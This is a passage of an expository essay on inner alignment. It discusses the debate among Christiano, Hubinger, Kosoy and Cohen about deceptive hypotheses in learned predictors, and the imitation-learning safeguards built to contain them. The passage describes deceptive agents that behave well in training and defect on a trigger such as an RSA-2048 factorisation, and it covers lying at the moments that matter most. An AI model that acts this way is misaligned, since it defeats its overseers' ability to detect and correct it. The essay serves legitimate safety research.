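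### Do trained networks have the problem?

Christiano worries about networks partly because, like the universal prior, they cover a very broad range of hypotheses and favour simple ones. He leaves open how much this worry matters in practice.

Hubinger makes the argument more specific with a toy model, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He imagines two agents that plan in the same way and differ only in their goals. One has the goal its trainers intended. The other has some unrelated goal and behaves well during training because that serves it. If K stands for description length, then

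K(intended agent) − K(deceptive agent) ≈ K(intended goal) − K(unrelated goal).

Almost any unrelated goal will do, so it can be very simple, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. The calculation is sound if we assume two agents that plan towards explicit goals, but it doesn't show that training a network produces such an agent, or that training favours short descriptions strongly enough for the difference in complexity to matter.

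Kosoy objected that the deceptive agent must be able to tell training from real use. She suggested training a predictor on a large number of artificial worlds drawn from a simple prior, and letting it ask for help instead of predicting. If it gives outcome i a probability of p_i and the true probability is q_i, its reward is

1 − (1 − δ) × max_i (p_i + ε)/(q_i + ε),

where δ and ε are small positive numbers. Asking for help earns zero. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.001, an exactly correct prediction earns 0.1. If the predictor gives a 10 per cent chance to something whose true chance is 0.1 per cent, it loses about 44. Predicting is therefore worthwhile only if it is confident that it isn't greatly overestimating any outcome. Kosoy said that this particular formula was probably not quite right.

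If the real world is effectively another draw from the same prior, success in n artificial worlds should reduce the chance of failure in the real one to around 1/n. Hubinger replied that a useful system will read text from the internet, where it can learn what year it is and whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a huge number published as a code-breaking challenge. A deceptive agent could wait for such a sign, and the trainers can't reproduce it in training because they don't know the factors. Kosoy meant her predictor to train only on artificial data, with no access to the internet. Hubinger doubted that this could produce a system that could do much in the world.

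Hubinger also mentioned evidence that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. If so, training several networks and comparing their answers may not reveal the alternatives that a safe learner needs to consider. But some experiments have found that an imitator is more robust if it defers to its teacher when several networks disagree.

These findings concern ordinary errors and don't establish whether any network contains a hypothesis that predicts well to serve some other goal. Testing how strongly networks favour simple functions wouldn't establish this either, because an honest predictor and a strategic one can both be simple and can give the same answer to every test question. Even if a network imitated universal prediction well on the output of small, fast programs, we would learn little, because such programs can't simulate a civilisation.

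### Ask when the hypotheses disagree

If nobody can be sure of removing the bad hypotheses, it may be safer to keep the good one under consideration and take only actions it supports. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that learns to act like a particular person, called the demonstrator. This imitator starts with a prior over ways she might behave and updates it whenever she chooses an action herself.

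At each step the imitator ranks the hypotheses by their current weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance. If the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the imitator keeps the top two when α is 0.05 and all three when α is 0.005.

The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. If one hypothesis assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator turning left and 0.3 to her turning right, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator turns left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks her to choose.

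As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. If she would never press a button, the imitator won't press it, no matter how many other hypotheses predict that she would.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection needn't mean asking all the time. Let θ_t be the probability of a question at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Then the expected value of the sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

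|A| × α^−3 × (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, questions must become rarer, though they may never stop. The probability that the true hypothesis always stays in the set is at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent.

Their main safety theorem covers whole courses of events. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator in charge and the true hypothesis still in the set. This limit falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, so it is useful only for extremely improbable events. The theorem is valuable because it applies without restarts, whereas earlier theorems assumed that the learner could begin again in a fresh copy of the environment.

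The results require the true hypothesis to have some prior weight. An imitator can meet this requirement more easily than a learner that has to model the whole world, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates. But Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model of a real person will always be somewhat wrong. The safety theorem also requires an action to have the same effects whoever chooses it. And somebody has to set α well below w without knowing w, but Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on how to do this.

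They tried the method on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. She describes each restaurant by four yes-or-no features, and her habits for each client are one of 3^12, or 531,441, possibilities. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. With α at 10^−14, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of requests.

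The theorem's bound is much weaker than this, at about 2 × 10^50 if all 531,441 hypotheses start with equal weight. The method can therefore work much better than the proof guarantees, at least when the false hypotheses aren't adversarial.

### Two hundred bits behind

If the true hypothesis starts 200 bits behind its rivals, and they match everything the demonstrator does until the moment of decision, its weight stays at about 2^−200 of the total until then. If the threshold α is higher than that, the imitator drops the true hypothesis from its set, and the rivals can agree on a disastrous action without triggering a question.

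The bound contains α^−3 and 1/w. If both α and w are near 2^−200, these multiply to

2^600 × 2^200 = 2^800,

or about 7 × 10^240, before the smaller factors. In practice α should be lower still. At 2^−210 the truth stays in the set with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, but the bound grows by another factor of 2^30. It no longer excludes a question at every step for longer than any person will live. In the earlier illustrative ledger, the direct program was 9,793 bits behind the simulated agents, not 200.

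Much of this may come from the proof. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible, and in the forum discussion Cohen was 75 per cent confident that at least part of the weakness came from his proof technique rather than the method itself. But a better proof can't remove the problem entirely. Christiano describes a case with N hypotheses and N dangerous decisions, where at each decision at least one false hypothesis disagrees with the truth. Nothing distinguishes the true hypothesis in advance, so a safe learner has to ask every time. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w.

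KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", has this drawback. A KWIK learner must either give an accurate answer or admit that it doesn't know, and the aim is to limit the number of admissions. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses that each make definite predictions, and one is true. A learner that answers only when all the surviving hypotheses agree never makes a mistake, but it may have to ask 1,023 questions, because each answer might eliminate only one hypothesis. A learner that follows the majority makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving hypotheses. With 2^200 hypotheses, the first learner may need about 10^60 questions and the second may make up to 200 mistakes, and neither is acceptable when a decision is irreversible.

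### How many deceivers are there?

A single question at the right moment can expose a false hypothesis, even one with 2^200 times the weight of the truth. A large lead in bits therefore doesn't by itself require many questions, but more are needed when many false hypotheses give false answers at different moments. Christiano argues that a lead of 100 bits probably means there are around 2^100 deceptive hypotheses simpler than the truth, because there are about that many ways to add up to 100 bits to a deceptive program. If the added bits affect when each program gives a false answer, one question won't expose them all.

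Cohen thinks this is too pessimistic. Most false hypotheses fail quickly on ordinary data, often half of them at a time, so the true hypothesis gains weight much faster than in the worst case. The remaining deceivers are likely to lie when it matters most, many of them at the same moments. Spreading out their lies would help them as a group by using up the demonstrator's patience, but no single deceiver gains by lying at a less valuable moment.

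He also expects the honest hypothesis to be shorter than a deceptive one, which must compute both the truth and when to lie. Christiano replies that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate and run a longer one as part of its computation. In a model of a trillion bits, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended version were 100 bits longer than a deceptive one, a difference of one part in ten billion.

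Kosoy sketched a method that would need fewer questions. Suppose the hypotheses make definite predictions of 0 or 1, and the designers know that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign ones together have at most ε. The method discards every hypothesis with weight below δ and adds up the weight behind each prediction. It outputs a prediction if that prediction leads by more than ε or if the other has no support left, and otherwise it asks a question.

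A lead of more than ε means that the same side would win even without the malign hypotheses. Early questions each remove about half the remaining weight. Later ones may remove only one hypothesis, but there are at most about ε/δ of those left. The total is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, that is about 1,010 questions. But if the malign hypotheses hold nearly all the weight and the truth is 200 bits behind, ε/δ is still about 10^60. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the question for people who behave predictably, and expected something like (ε/δ)² for people who don't. He gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more.

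A practical system would also have to find and run these hypotheses. Christiano and Hubinger both think efficient training is more like searching for one good hypothesis than keeping a list of them. Running the whole list could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Even a short list can be dangerous if asking takes time. For example, a driver who gets control of a car just before a collision may not be able to prevent it. Christiano also worries that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

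### Goals for the near future

An agent that imitates a person can only do what she would do. Kosoy's other proposal is an agent that works out what a teacher wants and then pursues it by its own methods. This proposal belongs to the second tier of her plan in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, where the agent must choose safe actions while the true hypothesis and the malicious ones are all still credible.

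The agent predicts what the teacher will do at various times. It is confident when the true and malicious hypotheses agree and uncertain when they disagree. They can't disagree all the time, because a malicious hypothesis loses weight whenever the teacher acts differently from what it predicted. Kosoy expects attackers to delay the disagreement until late, so that a long period of observation won't expose them.

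She suggests that the agent should heavily discount the times it is uncertain about when it infers the teacher's goals. Suppose the hypotheses agree about a shopkeeper's behaviour for the next three months and disagree after that. The agent can learn that the shopkeeper wants to keep her stock dry, pay her suppliers and build up some savings. These are instrumental goals, which she pursues as means to other ends. The agent doesn't learn what the savings are for, because the evidence about that lies in the period it has discounted.

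A commenter on the post thought the approach resembled KWIK learning, and Kosoy agreed, since both avoid relying on uncertain conclusions. The commenter considered the approach decent for someone who is content with instrumental goals and plans to use the first agent to help build a better one. Kosoy thinks such a procedure could plausibly work but gives no proof.

Near-term goals can also be misleading. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on things it can easily measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, including customer goodwill and code quality. An agent serving the shopkeeper for three months could similarly increase her savings in a way that ruins her reputation the following year. To avoid this, it must infer from her behaviour now that she values her reputation, and the malicious hypotheses must agree.
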